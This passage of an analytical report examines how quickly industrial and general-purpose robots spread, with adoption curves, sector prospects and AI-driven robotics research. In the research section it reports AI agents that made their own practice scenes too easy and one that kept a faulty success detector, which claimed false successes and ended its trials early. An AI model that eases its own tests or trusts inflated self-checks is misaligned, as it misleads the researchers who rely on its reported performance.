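| Germany | 469 |
| Japan | 452 |
| United States | 323 |
| China | 193 |
| World | 152 |

These numbers are uncertain because they depend on employment statistics. IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) ranked China third in the world in 2024, with 567 robots per 10,000 workers. After IFR received new Chinese employment data, its *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* ranked China 22nd, with 166. It would have been badly wrong to conclude from the first figure that China's factories were nearly saturated with robots.

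More than 60 years after the first Unimate, the world average is one robot for every 66 factory workers. Even if each robot did the work of three people, robots would be doing less than 5% of the work in manufacturing.

### The S-shaped curve

New machines usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the most reluctant buyers remain. The standard model of this S-shaped curve is the logistic function,

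p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where p is the share of eventual users who have adopted the machine by time t, t₀ is the date at which half have done so, and r is the growth rate while the machine is still rare. In this model the odds of adoption, p/(1 − p), grow at the constant rate r. At 10% adoption the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, so they have to grow 81-fold. That takes

ln 81 / r ≈ 4.4 / r

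years, or about 15 years if r is 0.3.

The table applies the formula to two growth rates from the history of factory robots and to a faster hypothetical one. It also shows how long adoption takes to rise from one in 10,000 to 10%. The values of r are slightly lower than the yearly percentages because the formula compounds growth continuously.

| Growth while the machine is rare | r | From 0.01% to 10% | From 10% to 90% |
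|---|---|---|---|
| 11% a year (robots in use worldwide, 2012–2025) | 0.108 | 65 years | 41 years |
| 33% a year (robots in use in China, 2004–2024) | 0.283 | 25 years | 16 years |
| Doubling every year | 0.693 | 10 years | 6 years |

Most of the time a machine takes to spread passes before anyone outside the industry notices it, so a forecaster who starts counting when robots are already common in warehouses will get a much shorter time than one who starts with the first sale.

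The model's weakness is that it depends on the ceiling, the eventual number of users, which is almost impossible to estimate from early sales. In 2004 the robot market in rich countries looked nearly mature. The ceiling then rose as electronics makers and Chinese factories found uses for robots.

How long a machine takes to spread also depends on what counts as adoption. In a typical industry, half the firms start using an important innovation within five to ten years, though it often takes longer. But a firm counts as a user once it buys its first machine, and may take many more years to replace its old methods.

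### Tractors and robot vacuum cleaners

In one way, tractors are a closer parallel to general-purpose robots than welding arms are, because a farmer could use one without hiring an engineer. American farms had about 250,000 tractors in 1920, 1.6 million in 1940 and 4.7 million in 1960. Over those 40 years, the number of horses and mules on farms fell from about 25 million to 3 million.

Early tractors could pull a plow but were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops, so many farmers who bought one had to keep their horses. International Harvester's Farmall, launched in 1924, could do both jobs. Even with this more general machine available, the changeover from horses took more than 30 years, partly because the Depression left many farmers unable to afford a new tractor.

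Robot vacuum cleaners spread much faster than industrial robots. UNECE reported that they came on the market at the end of 2001 and estimated that companies had sold at least a million by the end of 2004. Industrial robots had taken 43 years to reach a working stock of 848,000. The vacuum cleaners were cheap, needed no installation, and did little harm when they got stuck. They also did only one job, and did it imperfectly.

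Professional service robots, which work outside factories in places like warehouses and hospitals, fall in between. Companies sold about 16,000 in 2012 and shipped almost 250,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). The number grew about 23% a year, but the mix of robots changed. Defense robots, mostly drones, made up almost 40% of the 2012 total, while transport and logistics robots were the largest group in 2025.

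### Robotaxis and delivery robots

Self-driving cars worked in demonstrations long before anyone could hail one. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) recalls attending a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had a license to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, where roughly 400,000 cars are registered. The night before he wrote the essay, a Waymo dropped him off somewhere other than his house, even though he had spent more than 20 minutes on the phone with customer support.

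Engineers spent most of those 39 years making the cars safe enough to use, so it would be misleading to call the whole period slow adoption. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, so customers have had about six years to adopt it, and they seem to have done so readily. The company gave about four million paid rides in 2024 and more than three times as many in 2025. Robotaxis are therefore good evidence that making a physical machine reliable takes a long time, but much weaker evidence that people are slow to use one that works.

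Sidewalk delivery robots suggest that factors other than safety also delay adoption. Starship Technologies, founded in 2014, makes small six-wheeled robots that carry food and groceries at about walking pace and could do far less damage than a car. By October 2025 it had made about nine million deliveries but had only around 2,700 robots. Restaurants can already pay people to deliver meals, and a robot that can't climb stairs or ring a doorbell can do only part of that job.

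### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse four different speeds. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer, as with the neural networks behind today's language models, which took about 60 years. Hype spreads much faster. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, but a year later nearly all the AI advertisements on the city's buses were for agents.

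The third speed is deployment at scale, which Brooks says typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. The fourth is reshaping the economy, which he says takes more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use. His examples include electrification and shipping containers, which eliminated much of the manual loading of cargo.

He adds that technologies often go through a "gold rush" when they first start to work in the laboratory, with major improvements every six months or so. This could easily describe robot models in 2026. If he is right, the rate at which their test scores are rising is very weak evidence of when they will be common in workplaces.

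Brooks chose the examples himself, and some of the intervals depend on which start and end dates he uses. For Linux, the free operating system, he counts from 1991 to 2012, when Microsoft adopted it. But Microsoft sold the main competing system, and by then Linux already ran a large share of the world's web servers and phones. He also leaves out smartphones, which became common in rich countries within about ten years of the first iPhone, although existing phone networks and customers who already carried phones helped them spread.

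A reader suggested that generative AI might shorten the cycle to perhaps ten years. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every one of his examples. His warning is fair, but it holds for robots only if the old causes of delay still apply.

### Does the old record apply?

Optimists can argue that industrial robots spread slowly because engineers had to program each one for each task, and the cost figures support this argument. Robot makers sold about $8.7 billion worth of industrial robots in 2012, but *World Robotics 2013 Industrial Robots* estimates that the complete systems, with software, other equipment and engineering, cost about $26 billion. The robots themselves made up only about a third of that cost. Müller writes that the share of companies using robots is still rather small, and that the specialists who install them are "quite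 often the bottleneck".

A robot that could learn a job from spoken instructions would avoid much of this expense. A company could hire one for a busy month, like a temporary worker, and a software improvement would reach every robot at once. On this view, the history of welding arms is a poor guide to how quickly such robots would spread, just as the history of mainframe computers would have been a poor guide to the spread of phone apps.

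Optimists have to explain why earlier promises of easier-to-use robots had so little effect. In 2005 UNECE expected better sensors, robot vision and safety systems to increase sales further. It also expected strong growth in humanoids, among other service robots, in 2005–2008, yet manufacturers built only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The 2013 report predicted that simple, low-priced robots would reach small and medium-sized companies, but in 2026 the IFR was still saying that easier programming was opening up new groups of customers. The optimists' best answer is that none of those robots could really learn a new task on its own. The slow spread of tractors is harder for them to explain, because tractors needed no programming.

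Some evidence also counts against the skeptics. Robot vacuum cleaners and Waymo's rides both grew much faster than Brooks's time scales suggest, and China sustained 33% growth for two decades with robots that had to be programmed. Factory robots are also a counterexample to the claim that physical machines always take longer to spread than people expect. The first forecast in the table comes from *The robotics industry world-wide* (2002), and the others come from the yearly reports already mentioned.

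| Forecast made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| About 2000 | Nearly 900,000 robots in use in 2003 | 800,000 |
| 2005 | 1.04 million in use in 2008 | About 1.03 million |
| 2013 | 192,000 installed in 2016 | About 297,000 |
| 2025 | 575,000 installed in 2025 | About 600,000 |

One forecast was too high, one was almost exactly right, and two were too low, the third forecast by a wide margin. These forecasts looked only a few years ahead and covered a product that already worked, so they are weak evidence of how long a new kind of robot will take to become useful, which is a much longer wait. Forecasts of when that will happen, such as Moravec's dates for household robots, have often been far too early. Skeptics have a stronger case when they predict delays in making robots reliable than when they predict delays in selling reliable ones.

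China's growth rate for industrial robots seems a reasonable starting point for estimating how fast general-purpose robots will spread in workplaces, since it is the fastest that any large economy has sustained for long. At that rate, adoption would take about 16 years to rise from 10% to 90% of eventual users. Doubling every year would cut this to six years, but would require robots that customers can use with as little preparation as a vacuum cleaner. Buyers could measure preparation by recording how long a robot takes to do useful work after delivery. A conventional arm usually takes weeks. If that falls to hours, and small companies that have never owned a robot start placing repeat orders, China's rate will be a poor guide to how fast general-purpose robots spread.

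## Prospects in logistics, farming, construction, mining and care

How much preparation a robot needs depends on both the robot and the workplace. A warehouse owner can level the floor, label every shelf and keep people out of the robot's way, and the layout will stay the same from day to day. A construction crew can do very little of this because its work changes the site every day. Rivière and Denain found that commercial robots handle objects mostly where the setting is stable, the task is simple and the owner can arrange the building around the machine. Robots there seldom encounter anything their engineers haven't tested, so their difficulty applying skills to new situations matters less.

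### Logistics

In October 2026 Scott Dresser, a vice president of Amazon's robotics business, told Ars Technica that the company had more than a million robots but only a few thousand arms that can pick things up, as 虎嗅网 reports. Most of the others carry shelves. A low machine drives under a shelf unit, lifts it and takes it to a worker, who removes the item a customer has ordered. This system, which Amazon acquired when it bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, eliminated most of the workers' walking without requiring robots to grasp individual items.

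Vulcan is Amazon's attempt to automate the remaining work of putting items into the shelves and taking them out. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025) describes how it puts items in. The shelves are fabric bins with elastic bands across the front. One machine pulls the bands aside, while a robot arm pushes the bin's contents over with a thin metal plank and senses the resistance. Small conveyor belts on the gripper then feed the new item into the gap. The table shows the results of 100,000 attempts at a working warehouse.

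| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% |
| Item did not go in, and the robot kept it for another try | 9.3% |
| An item fell on the floor | 3.8% |
| Other faults, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |
| Damage | 0.24% |

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. A robot working at its rate for 20 hours a day does the work of 2.3 people on eight-hour shifts. But a person still had to take each item out of its crate, check it and feed it to the robots. One person could supply only three robots, which together stow 672 items an hour, so this arrangement cuts labor per item by at most 64%.

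Faults reduce the saving further. At these rates, three robots would cause about 38 faults an hour, including about 30 items that end up on the floor. If each fault took a minute to fix, the work would take up more than half of a second person's time, and the saving would fall to about 40%. Hudson and colleagues conclude that reducing such faults matters most for expanding the system.

The picking version had more trouble. Between January and March 2025, Amazon's software sent it 6,561 requests that had already passed a suitability test. The robot tried to pick the item in 5,157 cases and succeeded in 4,690, so it completed 90.9% of its attempts but only 71.5% of the requests, mostly because it could not plan a safe grasp or get past the elastic bands. After each such failure, a mobile robot had to carry the whole shelf unit to a person, which can add to congestion.

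Both results are well below the 99% reliability that roboticists cited to Rivière and Denain for warehouse picking. Vulcan may have improved since early 2025, and lifting parcels off a conveyor is easier than reaching into a packed bin. Still, the hardest part of warehouse picking was clearly unsolved when Amazon collected these figures.

Amazon's plans have also changed. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Amazon would put more Vulcan robots in American and German warehouses in 2026, but Dresser now expects wider use in 2027. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). Even so, the company expects to more than double its number of robot arms during 2026.

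Manufacturing capacity is unlikely to keep Amazon from automating stowing. Its workers stow more than 14 billion items a year. One robot stowing 224 items an hour for 20 hours a day would stow about 1.6 million items a year, so fewer than 7,000 robots could handle the 80% of items the machine was designed to stow.

Other warehouse machines handle simpler loads. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads boxes for the clothing company Gap and seems to work faster than people. Humanoids are catching up in speed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Amazon Has Over 1.56 Million Workers and 1 Million Robots* (2026) describes a ten-hour contest in which a Figure humanoid sorted nearly as many packages as a human intern. In an earlier one-hour video from Figure, the robot was about four times slower than an average worker. A publicity contest against one intern is weak evidence,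 but a slow opponent probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

The effect on jobs is harder to establish. Amazon's average site had 670 employees in 2024, down from just under 1,000 in 2020, according to heise online's *Amazon "employs" over one million robots*. Robots may explain part of the fall, but opening many small delivery depots would also lower the average. According to Fortune's summary of internal documents obtained by the New York Times, Amazon hoped robots would let it avoid hiring more than 160,000 US workers by 2027 and aimed to automate 75% of its operations.

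Yet *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company plans record seasonal recruitment. The two plans are compatible. Amazon's sales are growing, and seasonal workers suit a short peak because the company can stop paying them afterward, while a robot costs almost as much idle as busy. Fortune reported that some Amazon teams once warned of running out of people to hire because warehouse workers leave so often. With that much turnover, an employer can make much of any workforce reduction without dismissing anyone.

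Automation also creates some jobs. Amazon says its most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more maintenance and engineering staff, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. Those staff are a small part of the workforce. At the Tracy warehouse, where workers have also moved into technical roles, a senior manager would not predict the long-term effect on jobs, including his own, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026).

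The jobs that remain may be more repetitive. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study that found 77% more non-severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses, but fewer severe ones. That is roughly what one would expect if workers walked and climbed less but reached for items faster. InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026) reports that Amazon disputes similar findings from a coalition of unions and says its rate of recorded incidents has fallen 43% since 2019.

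### Farming

A large field of wheat or corn is a fairly controlled setting. It has no traffic, the crop grows in rows, and satellite positioning can locate a tractor to within a few centimeters. By the late 2010s American farmers were using automatic steering on more than half the land planted with the main row crops, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Automatic steering alone saves little labor, because the driver usually stays in the cab to watch for obstacles, clear blockages and refill the seed. John Deere, the largest maker of farm machinery, aims to have a fully autonomous system for growing corn and soybeans by 2030.

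Weeding machines use cameras to distinguish weeds from crops, then kill the weeds with a blade, a laser or a drop of herbicide. They can tolerate a fairly high error rate, since they can kill a missed weed on the next pass.

Milking robots have worked on commercial farms since 1992. A cow walks into a stall to get feed, and an arm finds her teats, cleans them and attaches the milking cups. The stall keeps the cow almost still, which removes much of the difficulty. One robot typically serves about 60 cows. If each visits two or three times a day for seven minutes, the robot is busy for 14 to 21 hours. The farmer no longer has to milk at dawn but still fetches cows that won't come, treats sick ones and gets up when the robot sends an alarm at night.

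Soft fruit is much harder to harvest by machine. Strawberries on one plant ripen at different times, bruise easily and can be hidden by leaves. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *An autonomous strawberry-harvesting robot*, tested a machine whose gripper encloses a berry from below and cuts the stem, so that it hardly touches the fruit. It picked 50% to 97% of isolated or partly surrounded berries on the first attempt, but only 5% of those completely surrounded by others. With two arms it took 4.6 seconds per berry, while a good human picker might take two or three.

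The robot could make up for its slower picking by working long hours, but it would still miss the hidden berries. A grower who has to send people through the rows afterward to pick them saves much less than you would expect from the robot's success rate. Robots built since then may well do better, but they too must find nearly every ripe berry and damage almost none.

The second requirement is strict because shops sell berries in boxes. If a robot bruises 2% of its berries and a box holds 25, about 40% of boxes will contain at least one bruised berry (1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 0.40), which can go moldy and spoil the others. At the 0.24% damage rate of Amazon's stowing robot, about 6% of boxes would.

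Growers can make harvesting easier for robots by raising strawberries in waist-high troughs, where the fruit hangs clear of the leaves, or by training apple trees flat against wires. But replanting an orchard takes years. The short harvest season also makes it harder to recover a robot's price. A harvesting robot working 20 hours a day for ten weeks runs for 1,400 hours, compared with more than 7,000 hours a year for a warehouse robot on the same daily schedule.

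### Construction

Builders have strong reasons to want robots. The United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers, and the industry's productivity has barely grown in decades. Most of the robots in use do only one step, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying.

Layout robots do one of the easier construction tasks, driving across a bare floor and printing lines where the walls and pipes will go. Workers would otherwise measure and mark these by hand. Drywall machines spray filler over the joints between boards and sand it smooth, but people usually hang the boards. The Australian company FBR makes Hadrian X, a truck with a long boom that glues large blocks into walls. FBR has advertised speeds of up to 500 blocks an hour, more than a mason would normally lay in a day. People still prepare the foundations, supply the blocks and fit the windows and doors.

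A machine that speeds up one step of construction can save no more than the labor that step takes. Suppose a house takes 2,000 hours of labor, of which laying blocks takes 100. A robot that eliminated all 100 hours would save 5%. To save half the labor, a builder would need machines for many steps and would have to get each one to the site at the right time.

Crews also have to spend time setting up a machine in each new place. If a robot halves the time a task takes but needs two hours to move and calibrate, it saves time only on tasks that would take people more than four hours. Work on a long, straight wall easily takes that long, but work in a bathroom may not. Stairs stop most wheeled machines, and stacks of material block floors that were clear the day before. Walls also differ from the drawings, so a robot that relies on the plan can drill or cut in the wrong place.

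General-purpose robots would avoid some of this by doing several steps with one machine, but they would need the ability to transfer skills, which current robots lack. Earthmoving should be automated sooner, because a bucket doesn't need to place soil very precisely. The driverless wheel loader that runs Physical Intelligence's models in Utah is an early example.

Builders could also move some of the work into factories. A factory can make wall panels or complete bathrooms on a production line, where scripted robot arms already work well. Workers must still join the pieces on site, and repairs to existing buildings can't be done in a factory. Plumbers and electricians who do repairs will therefore probably keep their work longer than people who frame new houses.

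### Mining

Surface mines have automated driving on a large scale. Driverless haul trucks follow mapped roads between the digging machine and the dump site, and a central system assigns each truck its destination. This is a much easier problem than building a robotaxi because the mine owns the roads, controls who enters and can put a position tracker on every other vehicle.

The number of such trucks has grown quickly, mainly in China. The figures below come from GlobalData, as reported by S&P Global (2023), the trade site Mining Technology and GlobalData's own *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*.

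| Date | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | | 975 |
| July 2024 | 562 | 927 |
| July 2025 | 2,090 | 1,024 |
| 2026 | 3,843 | |

The latest count includes trucks equipped for autonomy that may still have drivers, and the dip in Australia may also come from a change in counting. Even so, China's total grew almost sevenfold from 2024 to 2026, while Australia, which had about three-fifths of the world's autonomous haul trucks in 2023, added only about 5% in the next two years. Many of the Chinese trucks are much smaller than Australia's, so they replace more drivers per ton of rock. Skillings reports that the Chinese company EACON has delivered more than 3,000 autonomous trucks, and that the Japanese maker Komatsu has put its 1,000th very large autonomous truck into service.

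A driverless truck that runs nonstop can replace at least four drivers, since a week has 168 hours and each driver works 40. Mines are often remote, which makes drivers expensive to house and fly in. If all of China's 3,843 trucks ran nonstop without drivers, they would do the work of about 16,000 people.

Most mining equipment still has an operator on board. Autonomous, autonomous-ready and remote-controlled machines make up about 4.2% of the main types of mining equipment worldwide, according to Mining Technology. In Australia, well over 10% of haul trucks are autonomous or autonomous-ready, but many still have drivers. Smaller sites are now starting to automate too. Heidelberg Materials, which makes cement and gravel, plans to equip more than 100 quarry trucks for autonomous driving over three years.

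Automation is less advanced in underground mining because satellite signals don't reach the tunnels, the space is tight, and blasting changes the layout. Operators can drive loaders from the surface by remote control, which protects them from rockfalls and saves the trip underground, but each operator still does much the same job. Maintenance remains manual everywhere. A mechanic working on a haul truck may have to free a corroded bolt, trace a leak or change a tire four meters tall, and breakdowns vary. Autonomous trucks also have sensors and computers that need repair.

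### Care

Care robots have to work in small rooms and handle people who may be frail, confused or frightened. A robot that lifts someone out of bed has to support most of their weight without pinching their skin, and respond if they suddenly grab the rail. A robot that bathes someone also has to cope with water and bare skin. Robotic feeding arms have been on sale for more than 20 years, but they mainly serve people who can sit up, operate a control and take food from a spoon. People who have trouble swallowing need a caregiver who will notice if they start to choke.

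Japan has tried hardest to bring robots into care homes, because 30% of its people are 65 or older and it has too few care workers. Its government has subsidized care robots since 2015. Most are aids rather than autonomous workers. Some help staff lift residents, some help residents walk or use the toilet, and others are sensors that alert staff when a resident falls or leaves the bed.

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) used a 2017 survey of about 860 Japanese nursing homes to examine whether robots reduced employment. Simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a growing home may buy robots and hire people at the same time. The study therefore relied on differences in robot subsidies between prefectures, which gave otherwise similar homes different incentives to buy. It estimated that adopting robots raised the number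 of care workers by 28%, nurses by 39% and total employment by about 26%, according to Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026). Homes with robots also had less difficulty keeping staff.

All the extra employees were on flexible, often part-time contracts, so hours worked probably rose by less than 26%. Some of the new staff may have come from nearby homes without robots, which would make the national gain smaller. The method also assumes that prefectures with generous robot subsidies weren't helping care homes recruit in other ways. Such a large effect from lifting aids and bed sensors is some reason to suspect that they were. Still, the result is good evidence that the robots of 2017 didn't let homes manage with fewer people.

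Evidence on how robots affect the quality of care is mixed. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that robots were associated with fewer pressure sores, less use of restraints and more staff time for tasks that need a human touch. They also found more falls in homes with robots that help residents move, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more by themselves.

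A robot can also add work without improving care. The anthropologist James Wright watched a Japanese care home try several robots. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he describes how staff soon stopped using a lifting machine because wheeling it from room to room took time they would rather have spent with residents.

Safety rules will slow any robot that works alone. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers robots that carry people or physically assist them, and is meant to make manufacturers find and limit the hazards. To show with 95% confidence that a lifting robot drops fewer than one person in 100,000 lifts, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 lifts without a drop. A care home with 50 residents who each need six lifts a day would take 1,000 days to reach that number, and 100 such homes would take ten. Evidence could therefore build up quickly once a robot was good enough to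 work with a nurse standing by.

Many people may not want a robot caregiver. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of US adults said they would not want one for themselves or a relative. Nobody had used such a machine at the time, and attitudes may change. Some people might prefer a robot to a stranger for help with washing or using the toilet, but still want a person for company. Rodney Brooks predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028. About a year remains, and the prediction looks likely to hold.

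### Why the last 5% can keep a person on site

Suppose robots can do 95% of a job, and the remaining 5% comes up unpredictably and can't wait. The employer still needs 5% of the workers who used to do the job at each site, and at least one per site.

| People who did the job at the site | People still needed | Jobs eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | None |

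Real employers would need somewhat more people than this, because several robots can get stuck at once. Big warehouses are near the top of the table. A dairy farm, a plumber's van or the night shift in a small care home is near the bottom, where even very good robots may eliminate no jobs. Large, controlled sites therefore have an advantage, because their robots fail less often and the same people can deal with failures across many robots.

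Employers can sometimes avoid keeping a worker on site to do what the robot can't do by itself. If the robot's hands are capable of the remaining work, a teleoperator in another city can take over, and one operator can serve many small sites. Some failures, such as a dropped parcel, can also wait until morning, though a resident who has fallen needs help immediately. Where someone does have to be on site, they will have time to spare, and it makes sense to give them other work. A care worker who spends half as long lifting residents might look after more of them or talk to them more.

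### The likely order

The ranking below orders the sectors by when robots will do most of the physical work that people now do in them. If it went by the first large deployment instead, farming and mining would be ahead of warehouse picking.

| Rank | Sector | Earlier tasks | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistics | Moving shelves, unloading boxes, sorting parcels | Packed bins, odd-shaped items, deliveries up stairs |
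| 2 | Mining | Hauling and drilling at the surface | Underground work, repairs |
| 3 | Farming | Field crops, weeding, milking | Soft fruit, sick animals, broken machinery |
| 4 | Construction | Earthmoving, layout, long straight walls | Renovation, plumbing, wiring |
| 5 | Care | Monitoring, fetching, help with lifting | Bathing, feeding, lifting with no staff present |

Logistics is likely to be automated first because most of its remaining work involves picking things up and putting them down, so an improvement in one task helps with the others. Mining sites are as controlled as warehouses, but once the trucks drive themselves, many of the remaining workers are mechanics and underground crews, whose work varies much more. Mining could still follow soon after logistics.

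Farming ranks third mainly because its fields and barns stay in the same place and farmers can plant or build to suit machines. The differences in timing between types of farm matter more than farming's overall rank, since a grain farm may need hardly any workers long before a strawberry farm can do without pickers. Construction could overtake farming if builders moved most of their work into factories, though that would do little to automate renovation.

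Care's placement in the table is the least likely to be wrong. A care robot needs good hands and very high reliability in a changing setting. Many homes and night shifts also have too few staff for one person to help several robots. Residents have to agree to a robot's help, and some will refuse.

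## How advanced AI could speed up robotics or do without it

This order of sectors is based on the assumption that human engineers improve the robots and human workers build them. Advanced AI could change that by doing robotics research or by running robots that build more robots. It could also make human manual workers so productive that the economy needs fewer robots.

### AI systems that do robotics research

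Robotics researchers spend much of their time running a robot, working out why it failed, changing the software, putting the objects back and trying again. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) lists parts of this loop that still depend on a person, such as interpreting failures, choosing what to change next and comparing noisy test results. These are cognitive tasks, so AI could take them over while robots are still clumsy.

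Researchers first had language models work on simulated robots, which can fail with almost no consequences. In Eureka, a 2024 system, a language model wrote the reward, the formula that scores a robot's attempts during training, and revised it after seeing the results. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *ENPIRE* that Eureka relied on a simulator running thousands of attempts a minute. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran experiments on a simulated four-legged robot. The agent's work was more a mix of research and fixing engineering problems than a search for the best settings.

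ENPIRE moves the loop to real robots. People first give a coding agent a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. The agent writes software that recognizes success and resets the scene, and people assess that software. Without further human help, agents then read research papers, choose a training method, edit the code, run the robot and study the logs. They reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie.

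The 99% success rate counts any run in which the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44% of them would reach the same figure (1 − 0.56^8 ≈ 0.99). They aren't independent, because the robot can react to its last failure, but the result still measures recovery from failure as much as precision. Simulation was also a poor guide to real performance, since all three AI agents that Xiao and colleagues compared solved the block task in simulation, but two of them failed at it on a real robot.

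Using eight robots instead of one made this kind of research a little over twice as fast. It cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, and for the pin task from more than 90 minutes to about 40. Each robot stood idle for more of the time, because the agents spent longer reading one another's results.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested whether such gains hold up in new conditions. AI agents had up to 12 hours to practice each of five tasks on a real two-armed robot, including stacking blocks and standing a cup upright, and had to reset the scene themselves. An operator then set up ten new scenes per task. Programs written by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 70% on average, those by GPT-6 Astra 41% and those by Opus 5 36%. Six practice runs had ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten new scenes, and two succeeded in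 only four.

The agents had made their own practice too easy. Only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice starts on the block-pushing task required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. Agents also held on to mistaken lessons. One agent, working in simulation, built a success detector and saved it for later sessions. The detector wrongly classified many failures as successes: 91% of the 699 attempts it marked as successful were not. The agent stopped trying whenever the detector reported success. Its final success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same set-up.

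Human researchers make mistakes like these too, and AI agents have an advantage in sharing what they learn. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 47% of a set of hard simulated tasks when it started from scratch, and 61% with a library of code that Opus 5 had written. *EndoRSI* (2026) applies the same kind of loop to a medical robot. Its coding agent rejects and revises control programs for an endoscope after physical tests, within limits that people set.

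These systems all improve software, and none designs a better robot hand. A supplier would still have to make such a hand, and engineers would still have to test it for wear. Wang and colleagues' robots wore through their gripper pads during practice. The team also found it hard to simulate a 22-joint robot hand accurately, so an AI designing such hands couldn't simply test them on a computer.

Physical steps limit how much AI can speed up a project. If making parts and running trials takes 40% of the project's time, AI that did everything else instantly would make the project 2.5 times faster (1/0.4). If those steps take 10%, the limit is tenfold. Their share is probably much smaller for control software than for hardware, where a single test of a robot hand's working life could take 500 days. AI should therefore improve robots' skill sooner than their durability.

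### AI that directs human workers

AI could also raise physical output without any robots. A worker with a camera and an earpiece could repair a machine by following an AI's instructions, while other AI systems plan the factory's schedule and order its parts. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought estimated that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiplied three gains (2 × 3 × 2 = 12) and rounded down.

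| Source of the gain | Their factor | Basis | More cautious factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers perform like the best | 2 | Workers three standard deviations above average produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average | 1.3 |
| Ordinary firms perform like the best | 3 | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive | 1.2 |
| More people do manual work | 2 | Office workers change jobs once AI can do their work | 1.5 |

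The factor of 1.6 for individual workers would be hard to reach. In a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 is three standard deviations above average, and some of that worker's advantage comes from strength, speed and years of practice, which instructions through an earpiece can't supply. If AI closed half the gap between 1 and 1.6, the factor would be 1.3. It could be higher in skilled trades, where a novice with expert guidance might do work they couldn't otherwise attempt.

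The factor for firms looks the weakest. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Binder, examines the same question with US data. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Differences in management, research, computing and education explain about a third of the spread between plants. The rest comes from sources such as location, pricing and measurement error, which AI managers couldn't fix. A third of 50% is about 17%, so the factor would be about 1.2. Davidson and Hadshar look at rarer firms, roughly the top 2%, but part of those firms' lead must come from better equipment and better workers. The gain from better workers is already counted in the first factor.

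Physical activities take up 35% of US work hours. Doubling those hours would require more than half of all other work hours, and raising them by half would require about a quarter. Some displaced office workers would rather stop working than work on a building site. Poorer countries have less room to expand their manual workforce because most people there already do manual work, although tractors could free many of them from farming.

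The cautious factors multiply to about 2.3. Even that gain would need more machinery, materials and energy, since a steel mill that already runs day and night can't double its output just by giving its workers better instructions. A doubling still seems more defensible than a tenfold rise, and it would be large by historical standards, since physical output now takes decades to double. It could begin as soon as AI can do the work of managers and engineers, but it would happen only once because human workers, unlike robots, can't be manufactured.

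### Robots that build robots

Some researchers expect an industrial explosion, meaning rapid, compounding growth of physical production once robots can build more robots and factories. The usual measure of its speed is the robot doubling time, which is how long it takes the number of working robots to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimated the initial doubling time in two ways, both of which assume today's machinery and plenty of AI able to control it.

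One method estimates how long a factory takes to produce as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would need 5.4/2.6 ≈ 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar write billions instead of trillions, which must be a slip, because $2.6 billion would be only about $200 per American factory worker. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also uses Bureau of Economic Analysis data and puts all private plant and equipment at about $27 trillion.

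Davidson and Hadshar reduce the doubling time from two years to one or less by assuming that AI control would cut it by a factor of two to four. This is largely the same gain from better workers and better-run firms. If AI raised productivity by only 17%, the doubling time would be about 1.8 years.

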